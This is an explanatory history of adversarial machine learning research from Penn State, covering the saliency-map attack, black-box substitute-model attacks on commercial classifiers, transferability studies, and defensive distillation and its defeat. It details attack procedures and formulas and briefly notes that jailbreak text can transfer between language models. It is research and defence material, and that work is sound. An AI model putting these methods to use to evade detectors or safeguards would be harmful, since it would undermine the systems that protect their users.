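# Patrick McDaniel's adversarial machine learning research and the origins of the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning

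## Adversarial examples and the first Penn State attack, 2013 to 2015

Patrick McDaniel is a computer-security researcher who worked at Pennsylvania State University (Penn State) until 2022, when he moved to the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Nicolas Papernot, now a professor at the University of Toronto, was his doctoral student at Penn State. In 2018 the US National Science Foundation chose McDaniel to lead the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, a multi-university center on the security risks of machine learning. The research that he and Papernot had published since 2015 is the natural place to look for the origins of the center's agenda.

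Most of that research deals with adversarial examples, which are inputs slightly and deliberately altered to make a machine learning model get them wrong. For example, a model might classify an altered picture of a 3 as an 8, often with high confidence, even though a person still sees a 3.

### Classifiers, perturbations and distances

A classifier is a function. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns one probability per class. Many of the early experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each MNIST image is 28 by 28 pixels, so the input is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1, and the output is ten probabilities, one for each digit. The layers of a neural network turn the input $x$ into ten raw scores $Z(x)$, the logits. A last step, softmax, converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

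$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

With three classes, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability.

To make an adversarial example, an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to a legitimate input. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, wrote the attacker's task as an optimization problem:

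$$\arg\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad F(x+\delta) = y^*$$

The attacker wants the smallest perturbation that makes the network produce a chosen output $y^*$. Deep networks are neither linear nor convex, which makes an exact solution very hard to find, so practical attacks use a small perturbation that has not been proven to be the smallest. An attack is targeted if the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

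"Smallest" also needs a measure of size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three in common use:

- L0 distance counts the features (here, pixels) that changed.
- L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance: square each change, add the squares, take the root.
- L∞ distance is the largest change to any one feature.

These measures can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. Turning 32 black pixels fully white gives an L0 distance of 32, an L2 distance of about 5.7 and an L∞ distance of 1. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives distances of 784, 2.8 and 0.1. The first perturbation is much smaller by L0 but larger by the other two measures. Carlini and Wagner declined to name a best measure because none matches human perception perfectly, and the research groups of the period each favored a different one.

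Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and can use them to compute the model's gradients, which measure how fast an output changes with each input. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs.

### What researchers knew by 2015

Security researchers had for years studied how attackers evade classifiers, mostly spam and malware detectors. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) sorted attacks by whether the attacker corrupts the training data or only the inputs to a finished model, by the kind of harm, and by how narrowly the attack is targeted. It modeled the contest as a game in which a defender picks a learning algorithm and an attacker, who may know which one, picks a way to manipulate the data. A spammer who disguises the telltale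 words in a message to get it past a filter changes only the input, and so does an attacker who makes an adversarial example.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) described a general method for evasion in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013. A malware detector computes a score that is positive for malicious files. The attacker starts with a malicious file and uses the gradient of the score to find changes that lower it, staying within a fixed distance of the original file. A low score is unreliable in regions with no training data, so the researchers added a term that steers the search toward typical legitimate files. They tested the method mainly on malware in PDF files, where an attacker can add content but cannot feasibly remove it, and found the detectors easy to evade. They also considered an attacker who does not have the trained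 model and instead gathers similar data, trains a surrogate model and attacks that. The Penn State group developed a similar approach in 2016.

The work on deep networks started instead from the question of what image classifiers learn. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues were studying this when they coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest perturbation, measured by L2 distance, that would move an image into a chosen class. To find it, they used a standard optimizer (L-BFGS) to minimize a combination of the perturbation's size and the network's error on that class. The search succeeded for every image they tried, in every network they studied.

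Random noise strong enough to make MNIST digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while computed perturbations about a sixteenth as strong caused every digit to be misclassified. Some of the examples also fooled networks that the researchers had trained separately, a property now known as transferability.

Szegedy and colleagues thought of adversarial examples as rare pockets in the space of inputs, hard to hit by chance. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simpler cause, that small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the output. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If it has 784 inputs and the average absolute weight is 0.1, an attacker can raise each input with a positive weight by 0.1 and lower each input with a negative weight by 0.1.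 Each change then pushes the score in the same direction by 0.01 on average, so all 784 together move it by 7.84.

In a two-class model that converts its score to a probability with the logistic function, a shift of that size can raise the probability from 2% to 98%. If the attacker chose the directions at random, the changes would mostly cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.28 if all weights were equal in size. The attack's effect grows with the number of inputs, while the L∞ distance stays at 0.1.

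Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they come close enough, because designers choose components that behave in nearly linear ways to make training easier. On that view an attacker can treat the network as linear around the input and take the same kind of step. This is the fast gradient sign method:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

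Here $J$ is the loss that training reduces, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y$ is the correct label and $\epsilon$ limits the change to each pixel. The attacker computes one gradient and needs no search. With $\epsilon$ at 0.25 on MNIST, a maxout network, a type of neural network, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People could still read the digits easily.

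The linear explanation for adversarial examples has held up less well than the fast gradient sign method. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation directly and found more non-linearity along the fast gradient sign direction than along a random one, the reverse of what the explanation predicts. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) covers several competing accounts, including one that attributes adversarial examples to features that help prediction but break easily. The arithmetic still holds for linear models, but the cause in deep networks remained in dispute. An attacker doesn't need to know the cause, only a gradient that indicates how to change the input.

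### The saliency-map attack

The Penn State group's own attack, from November 2015, aimed to change as few features as possible. Papernot and colleagues had inputs such as malware in mind, because a program is much harder to alter without breaking it than a photograph, in which an attacker can slightly change every pixel. Later researchers call the method the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, the name used in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018).

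The attacker first computes the Jacobian, a table of how much each output would change if each input rose slightly. For MNIST, it has 784 times 10 entries. An attacker who knows the network's weights can compute it with the chain rule, working forward from the input one layer at a time. The fast gradient sign method uses the gradient of a single number, the training loss, whereas the Jacobian keeps the effect on each class separate, so the attacker can steer the network toward a chosen class.

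The group illustrated the idea with a tiny network trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs. With the first input at 1, moving the second from 0.37 to 0.43 raised the output from 0.11 to 0.95. Where either input was near 0, the derivatives were small, so a slight change to the inputs had little effect on the output.

Next comes the saliency map, which scores each input feature by its usefulness to the attacker. For target class $t$, let $\alpha_i$ be the derivative of the target's output with respect to feature $i$, and let $\beta_i$ be the sum of the derivatives of all the other outputs. Then

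$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \alpha_i < 0 \text{ or } \beta_i > 0 \\ \alpha_i\,|\beta_i| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A feature scores well if increasing it raises the network's output for the target class and lowers its outputs for the other classes. The attacker increases the highest-scoring feature, recomputes the Jacobian at the new point, and repeats until the network assigns the input to the target class or the number of altered features reaches a limit.

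On MNIST very few single pixels passed this test, so the group scored pairs. For example, a pixel with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.1$ fails alone, as does one with $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = -6$, but together they have $\alpha = 4.5$ and $\beta = -5.9$, which passes with a score of 26.55. The group also took derivatives of the logits instead of the probabilities, because softmax produced extreme derivative values that made the map less accurate. The attack set each chosen pixel to full brightness in one step, then removed it from the search.

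The target was a small convolutional network of the LeNet type, with 99.41% accuracy on the MNIST test set. Papernot and colleagues took 10,000 images from each of three subsets of the data and tried to turn every image into each of the nine wrong digits. In these 270,000 attempts, the attack could change at most 14.5% of an image's pixels. It succeeded 97.10% of the time and took less than a second per example. Successful examples changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784. The average including failures was 4.44%. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked only 64.7% of the time.

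The group also claimed that people cannot perceive the perturbations, but its evidence shows only that people could still read most of the altered digits. Online participants were asked whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. They correctly classified 95.3% of unaltered digits and about 90% of those with less than 14.29% of pixels changed. Beyond that threshold, the rate fell to 71%. The two questions did not test whether participants noticed the stray white pixels.

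Success on MNIST also did not show how well the attack would work on larger images. The group saw no reason to expect trouble with bigger networks, but the attack had to score pairs of pixel values. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which make about 307,000 pairs. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three values per pixel, makes more than eleven billion. Carlini and Wagner later described their L0 attack as the first published attack to cause targeted misclassification on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

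The group first tried to defend the network by adding 18,000 adversarial examples to its training data. When they attacked the retrained network, the success rate fell by 7.2% and the average number of altered pixels rose by 37.5%, so the attack was harder but still usually worked. They next proposed defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened output probabilities. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the method, also described both existing attacks as versions of one procedure that estimates which input features the output is most sensitive to and then chooses a perturbation. The fast gradient sign method changes every feature slightly, while the saliency map method changes a few features by a large amount.

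### Threat models and the people behind the work

The 2015 paper also contains a taxonomy of attackers, and this is where the group's background in computer security shows most clearly. Papernot and colleagues listed four goals in rising order of difficulty. An attacker may want to lower the model's confidence, to cause any wrong answer, to produce some input that the model puts in a chosen class (meaningless speckles will do), or to push a particular input into a particular wrong class. The saliency-map attack pursues the last of these. They then ranked attackers by knowledge, from strongest to weakest:

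| What the attacker has | What the attacker can do with it |
|---|---|
| Training data, architecture and parameters | Reproduce the whole system, including its training |
| Architecture and parameters | Simulate the network and compute its derivatives, as in the saliency-map attack |
| Data similar to the training data | Train a different network and attack that one |
| Access to the model as an "oracle" | Choose inputs and watch how the outputs change |
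| A set of recorded inputs and outputs | Study the records, with no choice of inputs |

The attack is white-box, although it does not require the training data. The group wrote that it needs only knowledge of the network's "architecture", but they defined that word to include the weights.

Security researchers call such a set of assumptions a threat model. Papernot and Goodfellow observed in a December 2016 blog post, *Breaking things is easy*, that most machine learning had developed under a very weak threat model, with no opponent. Spelling out the assumptions lets a defender state which attackers a defense is supposed to stop and shows which cases nobody has tried. The group borrowed from cryptography, comparing the oracle attacker to a codebreaker who can choose which messages to encrypt, and the attacker with recorded pairs to a codebreaker who can only collect messages with their encrypted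 versions.

Huang's and Biggio's groups had already described attackers' goals and capabilities, and the Penn State researchers cited them. Their contribution was to apply this security practice to deep networks, where Szegedy and Goodfellow had been more interested in what adversarial examples reveal about learning and in using them to improve training. The Penn State researchers acknowledged that most of the attackers in their taxonomy had not yet been studied.

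The Army Research Laboratory, which employed co-author Ananthram Swami, sponsored the research through a cybersecurity alliance it set up with Penn State in 2013 to build a science of detecting, modeling and countering cyberattacks. Penn State valued the alliance at $23.2 million over five years, with an optional extension for another $25 million. McDaniel's *Biography* lists him as the alliance's program manager and lead scientist from 2013 to 2018, so he was already running a large multi-institution security program when the machine learning papers began.

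The other authors were Z. Berkay Celik of Penn State, Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon and Somesh Jha of the University of Wisconsin. Jha also co-wrote the defensive distillation paper. Of McDaniel's five co-authors on the 2015 attack paper, Jha was the only one Penn State named as a member when it announced the center in 2018.

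## Attacking a model without seeing inside it, 2016 to 2017

The saliency-map attack needs the network's weights, which companies that run classifiers as online services normally keep private. In 2016 the Penn State group turned to the "oracle" attacker from its taxonomy, who can only send inputs and see the outputs. Goodfellow, who had helped devise the fast gradient sign method, joined Papernot, McDaniel and three of their earlier co-authors on the work.

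Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, gave this attacker very little. If the target computes a probability $O_j(x)$ for each class $j$, the attacker sees only the winning class:

$$\tilde{O}(x) = \arg\max_j O_j(x)$$

The attacker does not know the target's architecture, parameters or training data, and has no large set of labeled examples. The lack of examples rules out an approach Biggio's group had considered, training a surrogate on similar data. Networks of the time learned from tens of thousands of labeled images, more than most attackers could collect. However, the attacker succeeds if the target gives any wrong answer.

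Labels alone give the attacker no gradient to follow, so the group trained a substitute model to imitate the target, using the target's labels for the training data. Because the attacker knows everything about the substitute, the white-box attacks work on it. Some of the resulting examples also fool the target, a property called transferability.

Choosing which inputs to send to the target model is the hard part. Even if every pixel of an MNIST image had to be fully black or fully white, there would be $2^{784}$ possible images, or about $10^{236}$. The group tried sending random noise, but the substitutes failed to learn from the target's outputs, probably because noise looks nothing like the digits.

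### Training the substitute

The published algorithm starts from a few realistic inputs and works outward:

1. The attacker collects a small seed set, for instance ten images of each digit, and picks a kind of network that suits the task.
2. The attacker sends the images to the target and records the labels.
3. The attacker trains the substitute from scratch on the labeled images.
4. From each image in the set, the attacker computes one new image and adds it to the set.
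5. After several rounds of steps 2 to 4, the attacker makes adversarial examples for the substitute and sends them to the target.

The group called step 4 Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. If $S_\rho$ is the set of images after $\rho$ rounds and $J_F$ is the Jacobian of the substitute $F$, the next set is

$$S_{\rho+1} = \{x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sign}(J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]) : x \in S_\rho\} \cup S_\rho$$

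The attacker takes the part of the Jacobian for the class that the target assigned to $x$. The sign of each entry determines whether that pixel gets brighter or darker, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the change, usually 0.1. If the entries for three pixels are 0.4, −0.2 and 0.05, the first and third pixels become 0.1 brighter and the second 0.1 darker. Papernot and colleagues reasoned that the substitute needs the most data along directions in which its output changes quickly. They cared much more about matching the target's decision boundaries, the surfaces that separate classes, than about the substitute's accuracy.

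The set doubles in each round, so 100 seed images become 6,400 after six rounds, and the target has to label all of them.

### The test on MetaMind

MetaMind ran an online service that trained neural networks on customers' data. The group uploaded the 50,000 MNIST training images, and 36 hours later the service returned a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. The group could query the classifier but could not see its architecture or parameters.

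They attacked the MetaMind network using two seed sets. The first was 150 images from the MNIST test set. The second was 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad, to rule out that the attack depended on the similarity between MNIST's training and test images. After six rounds, the MNIST-seeded substitute reached 81.20% accuracy and the trackpad-seeded one 67.00%, both poor results for MNIST. With the fast gradient sign method at $\epsilon = 0.3$, the MetaMind network misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples from the MNIST-seeded substitute and 78.72% of those from the trackpad-seeded one. The paper's two best-known numbers, 6,400 queries and 84.24% misclassification, come from different runs. The 6,400 queries were for the 100 trackpad digits, and the same arithmetic gives 9,600 for the 150 MNIST seeds.

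An inaccurate substitute was evidently good enough. The group saw the same with its own network, which it had trained to recognize 43 kinds of German traffic sign. That network misclassified between 64.24% and 69.03% of the examples, and a substitute with 60.12% accuracy did at least as well as two with 71.42%.

The substitute's architecture mattered more than the group's phrase "limited impact" suggests. Against a local MNIST model at $\epsilon = 0.4$, transfer rates ranged from 43.48% to 75.74% across nine architectures. The highest rate came from a substitute with the same architecture as the target, and the three lowest came from substitutes without convolutional layers, which are designed for images. Larger perturbations narrowed the gap between architectures.

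Perturbation size mattered most. At $\epsilon = 0.3$, each pixel can move by 30% of the range from black to white. People can still read such a digit, but they can also see that it has been altered. In one test on the local model, the transfer rate was 22.35% at $\epsilon = 0.25$ and 85.22% at 0.5. The saliency-map attack, which had changed about 4% of pixels in the white-box tests, also needed larger changes to transfer well. When the group used it on substitutes, changing 7.14% of pixels fooled the target only 14.70% of the time on average, and changing 28.57% fooled it 55.53% of the time.

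### Amazon, Google and the number of queries

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended the attack to services whose models were not necessarily neural networks. They uploaded MNIST to Amazon's and Google's machine learning platforms, which produced classifiers with about 92% accuracy. Starting from 100 MNIST test images, they trained two kinds of substitute for each service, a neural network and a logistic regression model. The table gives the share of 10,000 adversarial examples, all at $\epsilon = 0.3$, that each service misclassified.

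| Target and number of queries | Neural network substitute | Logistic regression substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% |
| Amazon, 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% |
| Amazon, 2,000 with refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% |
| Google, 800 | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| Google, 6,400 | 97.17% | 92.05% |
| Google, 2,000 with refinements | 91.57% | 97.72% |

The 800 queries behind the abstract's 96.19% and 88.94% figures came from three ordinary doublings of 100 seed images. Reservoir sampling, the query-saving technique the abstract introduces just before these figures, did not bring the number down to 800. The refinements cut a six-round attack from 6,400 queries to 2,000.

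Reservoir sampling picks a fixed number of items at random from a list, giving each item the same chance. The attacker lets the set double for the first $\sigma$ rounds, then extends only $\kappa$ randomly chosen images per round. Starting from $n$ seeds, the total after $\rho$ rounds is

$$n \cdot 2^{\sigma} + \kappa(\rho - \sigma)$$

Starting from 100 seed images, three rounds of doubling bring the total to 800 queries, and three more rounds of 400 images each bring it to 2,000. The saving is much larger over ten rounds, which take 3,600 queries instead of 102,400.

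The other refinement reverses the sign of $\lambda$ every few rounds, because repeated steps in one direction push pixel values past their limits. On a local neural network, this raised the share of test images on which substitute and target agreed from 78.01% to 89.28%. Adding reservoir sampling lowered agreement to 82.90%, still better than the original method.

These were easy tests, though they targeted real commercial services. According to Amazon's documentation, its service used logistic regression, the same simple technique as the substitute that was more successful at 800 queries. Google had not disclosed its method. The rates also include ordinary mistakes, since both classifiers already got about 8% of unaltered digits wrong. The group attacked only models it had created under its own accounts, so no other customers were harmed. It disclosed the attacks to MetaMind, Amazon and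 Google.

### Which kinds of model share mistakes

The attack relies on transferability, which researchers had mostly measured with a neural network on at least one side. Papernot and colleagues defined it as the number of inputs in a set $X$ whose perturbation $\delta_x$, computed for model $f$, also changes the answer of another model $f'$:

$$\Omega_X(f, f') = |\{x \in X : f'(x) \neq f'(x + \delta_x)\}|$$

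They measured transfer on MNIST both between models that use the same technique and between models that use different techniques. They tested neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines (which separate classes by the widest possible margin), decision trees (which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to single features), and nearest neighbor classifiers (which copy the label of the most similar training image).

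Some of these models needed new attacks. For a support vector machine, the attacker moves the input straight toward the boundary of the correct class. For a decision tree, the attacker finds a nearby branch that ends in a different class and changes only the features tested along the way.

To measure how often adversarial examples transfer between models of the same type, the researchers split the training data into five separate sets of 10,000 images and trained one model of each type on each set. The examples transferred between logistic regression models more than 94% of the time and between neural networks at least 49% of the time. The other three types were less vulnerable, but none was immune. No two models of the same type were trained on the same image, so shared training images cannot explain the shared mistakes.

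To test transfer across techniques, they trained one model of each type on the full training set. The support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples made for logistic regression, and the decision tree misclassified 87.42%. Depending on which model the examples were made for, the decision tree misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of them, and the neural network between 0.82% and 38.27%. A committee of all five models, deciding by vote, still misclassified up to 44.14%.

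The researchers tested whether transfer is "consistently strong" across machine learning, and the neural network's results do not support that. The comparison was also uneven, because perturbations made for the decision tree were about a tenth the size of most others. Some low rates may therefore reflect small perturbations rather than resistant targets. Still, the neural network's resistance here is consistent with the 84.24% at MetaMind, where the attacker used a slightly larger $\epsilon$ and, more importantly, a substitute of the same type trained on the target's own outputs.

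### From digits to photographs

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested transfer among five large networks that sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Transfer was common if any wrong answer counted, as the networks correctly classified only 5% to 39% of the examples that an optimization method had produced for one of the others. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, a second network gave that answer only 0% to 4% of the time.

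The researchers then attacked four networks at once, searching for a perturbation that would raise the average probability of the chosen label. A fifth network, not used in the search, gave that label 11% to 46% of the time. The improvement required larger perturbations, with a typical change of about 30 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale instead of 23.

Liu and colleagues also pointed out that the Penn State researchers had supplied the training data for the services they attacked. Liu's group attacked Clarifai, a commercial image-labeling service, without knowing its model or training data and without querying it to train a substitute. They judged subjectively that Clarifai returned labels unrelated to the true content for 76% of the targeted examples made with a group of networks, but labels close to the intended one for only 18%. For examples made with a single network, the figures were 57%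 and 2%.

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tested transfer attacks on four leading commercial platforms using real-world pictures. The attacks performed poorly on average, although some designs succeeded consistently. The Penn State result still shows that an attacker can succeed without inside knowledge of a model, but its success rates do not carry over to commercial image recognition in general.

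### Why examples transfer

The Penn State group's first explanation concerned gradients. If two models' gradients for an image have the same signs, the fast gradient sign method adds the same perturbation to the image for both. Papernot and colleagues compared these signs for each substitute and its target on the 10,000 MNIST test images. A chi-square test, which measures departure from independence, gave scores of 61,403 to 88,813, compared with 596 for random signs. The signs agreed most often in the center of the image, where the digits are, and agreed more as training went on.

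The correlation was real, but the scores did not track the attack's success. In the architecture comparison, the substitute with the lowest score had the highest transfer rate. On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues found that different networks' gradients were almost at right angles to each other, yet untargeted examples transferred well. The networks' decision boundaries did line up in the slices of input space that the team plotted.

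Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, again including McDaniel and Goodfellow, measured those boundaries in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). They first asked how many independent directions lead to a misclassification. A step along the gradient has the greatest effect on the loss, but a step at an angle to it may be enough. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of the greatest effect is enough. For directions at right angles to each other, the squares of these fractions add up to at most one, so at most $1/\alpha^2$ directions qualify. If a fifth of the effect is enough, the limit is 25 directions.

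For two fully connected networks on MNIST, the researchers found an average of 44.28 such directions that fooled the source network, of which 24.87 also fooled the target. A random mixture of the directions fooled the target 89% of the time. The paper's main result of about 25 dimensions comes from this pair. For two convolutional networks, the averages were 15.18 and 2.24. The more directions two models share, the more likely an attack on one will also fool the other.

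Next they measured the distance between the models' decision boundaries. Moving from a digit in an adversarial direction, they reached one network's boundary after an average L2 distance of 1.64, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. A perturbation of size 5 crosses both. For most pairs of models, the distance between the boundaries was smaller than the distance from the input to either one, even in directions unrelated to an attack.

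The data is part of the cause. The researchers shifted images of 3s and 7s along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, without using any model. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model and from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, but only from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network.

They also built a case in which transfer fails. In the images of 3s they gave two central pixels opposite signs, and in the 7s the same sign. A linear model cannot use that clue, but a quadratic model, which can multiply pixels together, can rely on it completely. Before the change, more than 60% of adversarial examples had transferred. Afterward, each model was still easy to fool, but the perturbations that fooled one did not affect the other. Vulnerable models that have learned different features can therefore have different weaknesses, so a defender could in principle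 block transfer without removing a model's own adversarial examples.

### Research in 2025 and 2026

Recent work shows more clearly how much transfer depends on the pair of models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than 100 transfer attacks and compared them under the same settings, with changes to each pixel limited to 16/255, or about 6% of the pixel range. Fast gradient sign examples made for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 54.6% of the time, but fooled a vision transformer, which has a very different design, only 11.9% of the time. Repeating the method in ten small steps raised success on ResNet-50 itself from 49.2% to 99.6% but lowered the rates to 36.5% on VGG-16 and 7.5% on the transformer. A perturbation can fit one model so closely that it works less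 well on others. Wang and colleagues also found that some published methods fail to beat established ones under equal conditions.

Training models on adversarial examples can make them more alike. Experiments in *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks crafted on these models transfer better to other models. Experiments in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that models trained this way come to share sensitive regions even when their architectures differ.

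Theorists have tried to explain what the models have in common. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that networks often represent more concepts than they have dimensions. The concepts then overlap, so an attacker can disturb one by manipulating another. In small artificial networks, the transfer of attacks between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the structure of the training data forced them to arrange concepts in the same way. The researchers present this as one sufficient cause among several and call transferability "incompletely understood".

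*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal values. Two networks can compute the same function with different internal representations. Any change to the input then affects both equally, but a change to one network's internal values generally has a different effect in the other. Among ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point, attacks on the input transferred and attacks on internal layers mostly did not. Researchers have also found that some text that gets past one language model's safeguards works on others.

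A failed attack is hard for security testers to interpret. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested detectors of faked images and found that transfer was strongly linked to shared pretraining, the general training that models receive before they learn a specific task. A low transfer rate may therefore mean only that the tester chose a poorly matched substitute.

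## Defensive distillation and how it was broken, 2015 to 2018

The Penn State group proposed its main defense in November 2015, the same month as the saliency-map attack. Papernot and colleagues adapted distillation, a method Geoffrey Hinton and co-workers had developed for compressing neural networks. In ordinary distillation, engineers train a large network and then train a smaller one to reproduce its probabilities. The Penn State group kept both networks the same size because it wanted resistance to attack rather than compression.

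### Training on softened probabilities

Both networks use a softmax with an extra number, the temperature $T$, which divides the logits:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j/T}}$$

At $T=1$ this is the ordinary softmax. At $T=20$, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The defender then proceeds in four steps:

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature.
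2. Run it on every training image at that temperature and record the probabilities.
3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the same images, still at the high temperature, using the recorded probabilities as labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new inputs.

An ordinary label identifies a badly written 7 only as a 7. The first network might give it a probability of 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1, from which the second network can learn that the two digits look alike. The group expected these softer labels to keep the second network from fitting its training images too closely. It also noted that perfect training would reproduce the first network, so any benefit depends on training being imperfect in practice.

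The group's main argument concerned the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that its own attack relies on. With $z_i$ for the logits and $\partial_j$ for the derivative with respect to input feature $j$, each entry is

$$\partial_j F_i = \frac{F_i}{T} \Big(\partial_j z_i - \sum_l F_l \, \partial_j z_l\Big)$$

Papernot and colleagues argued that, for fixed logits, a higher $T$ makes every entry smaller, so an attacker has to change the input more. This argument covers training, but for step 4, when $T$ drops back to 1, they offered only the intuition that sensitivity should stay low because the weights stay the same. They wrote that this needed further formal analysis.

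### The first results

The group tested the defense on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. For each data set, it tried to get 100 test images misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes, changing at most 112 features per image. The table gives the share of the 900 attempts on each data set that succeeded.

| Data set and temperature | Undefended network | Distilled network |
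|---|---|---|
| MNIST, T = 20 | 95.89% | 1.34% |
| MNIST, T = 100 | 95.89% | 0.45% |
| CIFAR-10, T = 20 | 89.9% | 16.76% |
| CIFAR-10, T = 100 | 87.89% | 5.11% |

The defense changed accuracy by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature. At $T=20$, accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10.

Distillation shrank the gradients enormously. Of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the number with an average gradient below $10^{-40}$ rose from 8 without distillation to 7,908 at $T=100$. The group took this as evidence of a smoother network, but it had run its computations in 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about $10^{-38}$ and stores anything much under $10^{-45}$ as zero.

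It also reported that the average smallest perturbation on MNIST rose from 1.55% of the features to 13.79% at $T=20$. This was the smallest perturbation that the saliency-map attack could find, so the figure would rise if the attack became less effective, even if smaller perturbations could still fool the network.

Nearly all of the evidence came from that one attack. Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that the defense might be vulnerable to other attacks, including the fast gradient sign method, though they thought it would probably help against those too. They did not expect it to start an arms race, and wrote that it was "not clear" how an attacker who knew about the defense could adapt.

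### Going around the defense

The group's own black-box paper, first posted in February 2016, describes one way to adapt an attack to defensive distillation. In the final version, from 2017, Papernot and colleagues distilled an MNIST network at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100 and attacked each distilled network with the fast gradient sign method. The defense worked when they computed the perturbations on the distilled network itself, but the attack succeeded at every temperature when they computed them on an undefended substitute trained to imitate it.

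The researchers called this kind of failure gradient masking. The defender removes the gradients that an attacker would follow but not the adversarial examples, which the attacker can still find by using the gradients of a substitute model.

The group compared distillation with adversarial training, in which the defender keeps adding adversarial examples to the training data. The outcome depended on the size of the perturbations, $\epsilon$. For a network trained with $\epsilon = 0.15$ and attacked with 0.3, direct attacks succeeded 10.12% of the time and attacks through a substitute 38.54%. The substitute attacks did better with less information, which suggests that training had masked the gradients. For a network trained with $\epsilon = 0.3$, the rates were only 0.91% and 1.31%. The group concluded that defenders should aim at larger perturbations, since protecting against only tiny changes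 to the training images mostly hides the gradients.

### Why the gradients disappeared

The more damaging challenge came in July 2016 from Carlini and Wagner at the University of California, Berkeley. Their paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, showed that an attacker could break the distilled network directly with small changes to the saliency-map attack.

The Penn State argument had assumed fixed logits, but training changes them. A network can still produce confident probabilities when its logits are divided by 100 if it learns to make them about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner measured this by adding up the absolute values of the logits for each image. The average total was 5.8 for an undefended network and 482 for one distilled at $T=100$. When the defender sets $T$ back to 1 after training, these larger logits enter the softmax undivided.

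In a network with two classes, for example, logits of 5 and 2 give the first class a probability $p$ of about 0.953. The derivative of $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.045, which is large enough for an attacker to use. Logits of 500 and 200 give a derivative of about $e^{-300}$, or $10^{-130}$, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as exactly zero, so the attacker's program has no gradient to follow. Dividing the logits by 100 before the softmax turns them back into 5 and 2 and restores a usable gradient. An attacker who knows $T$ can do this without retraining anything, and the predicted class stays the same.

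The version of the saliency-map attack also affected the test's result. The original attack took derivatives of the logits. Carlini and Wagner learned from the Penn State researchers that the attack on distilled networks had used the softmax probabilities instead, so the test relied on gradients that distillation drives to zero.

The logit version fails for a different reason. It treats every change in a logit as equally important. If changing a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, the attack rejects that pixel, even though the unlikely class's probability would remain practically zero. Distillation makes this problem worse by magnifying the logits.

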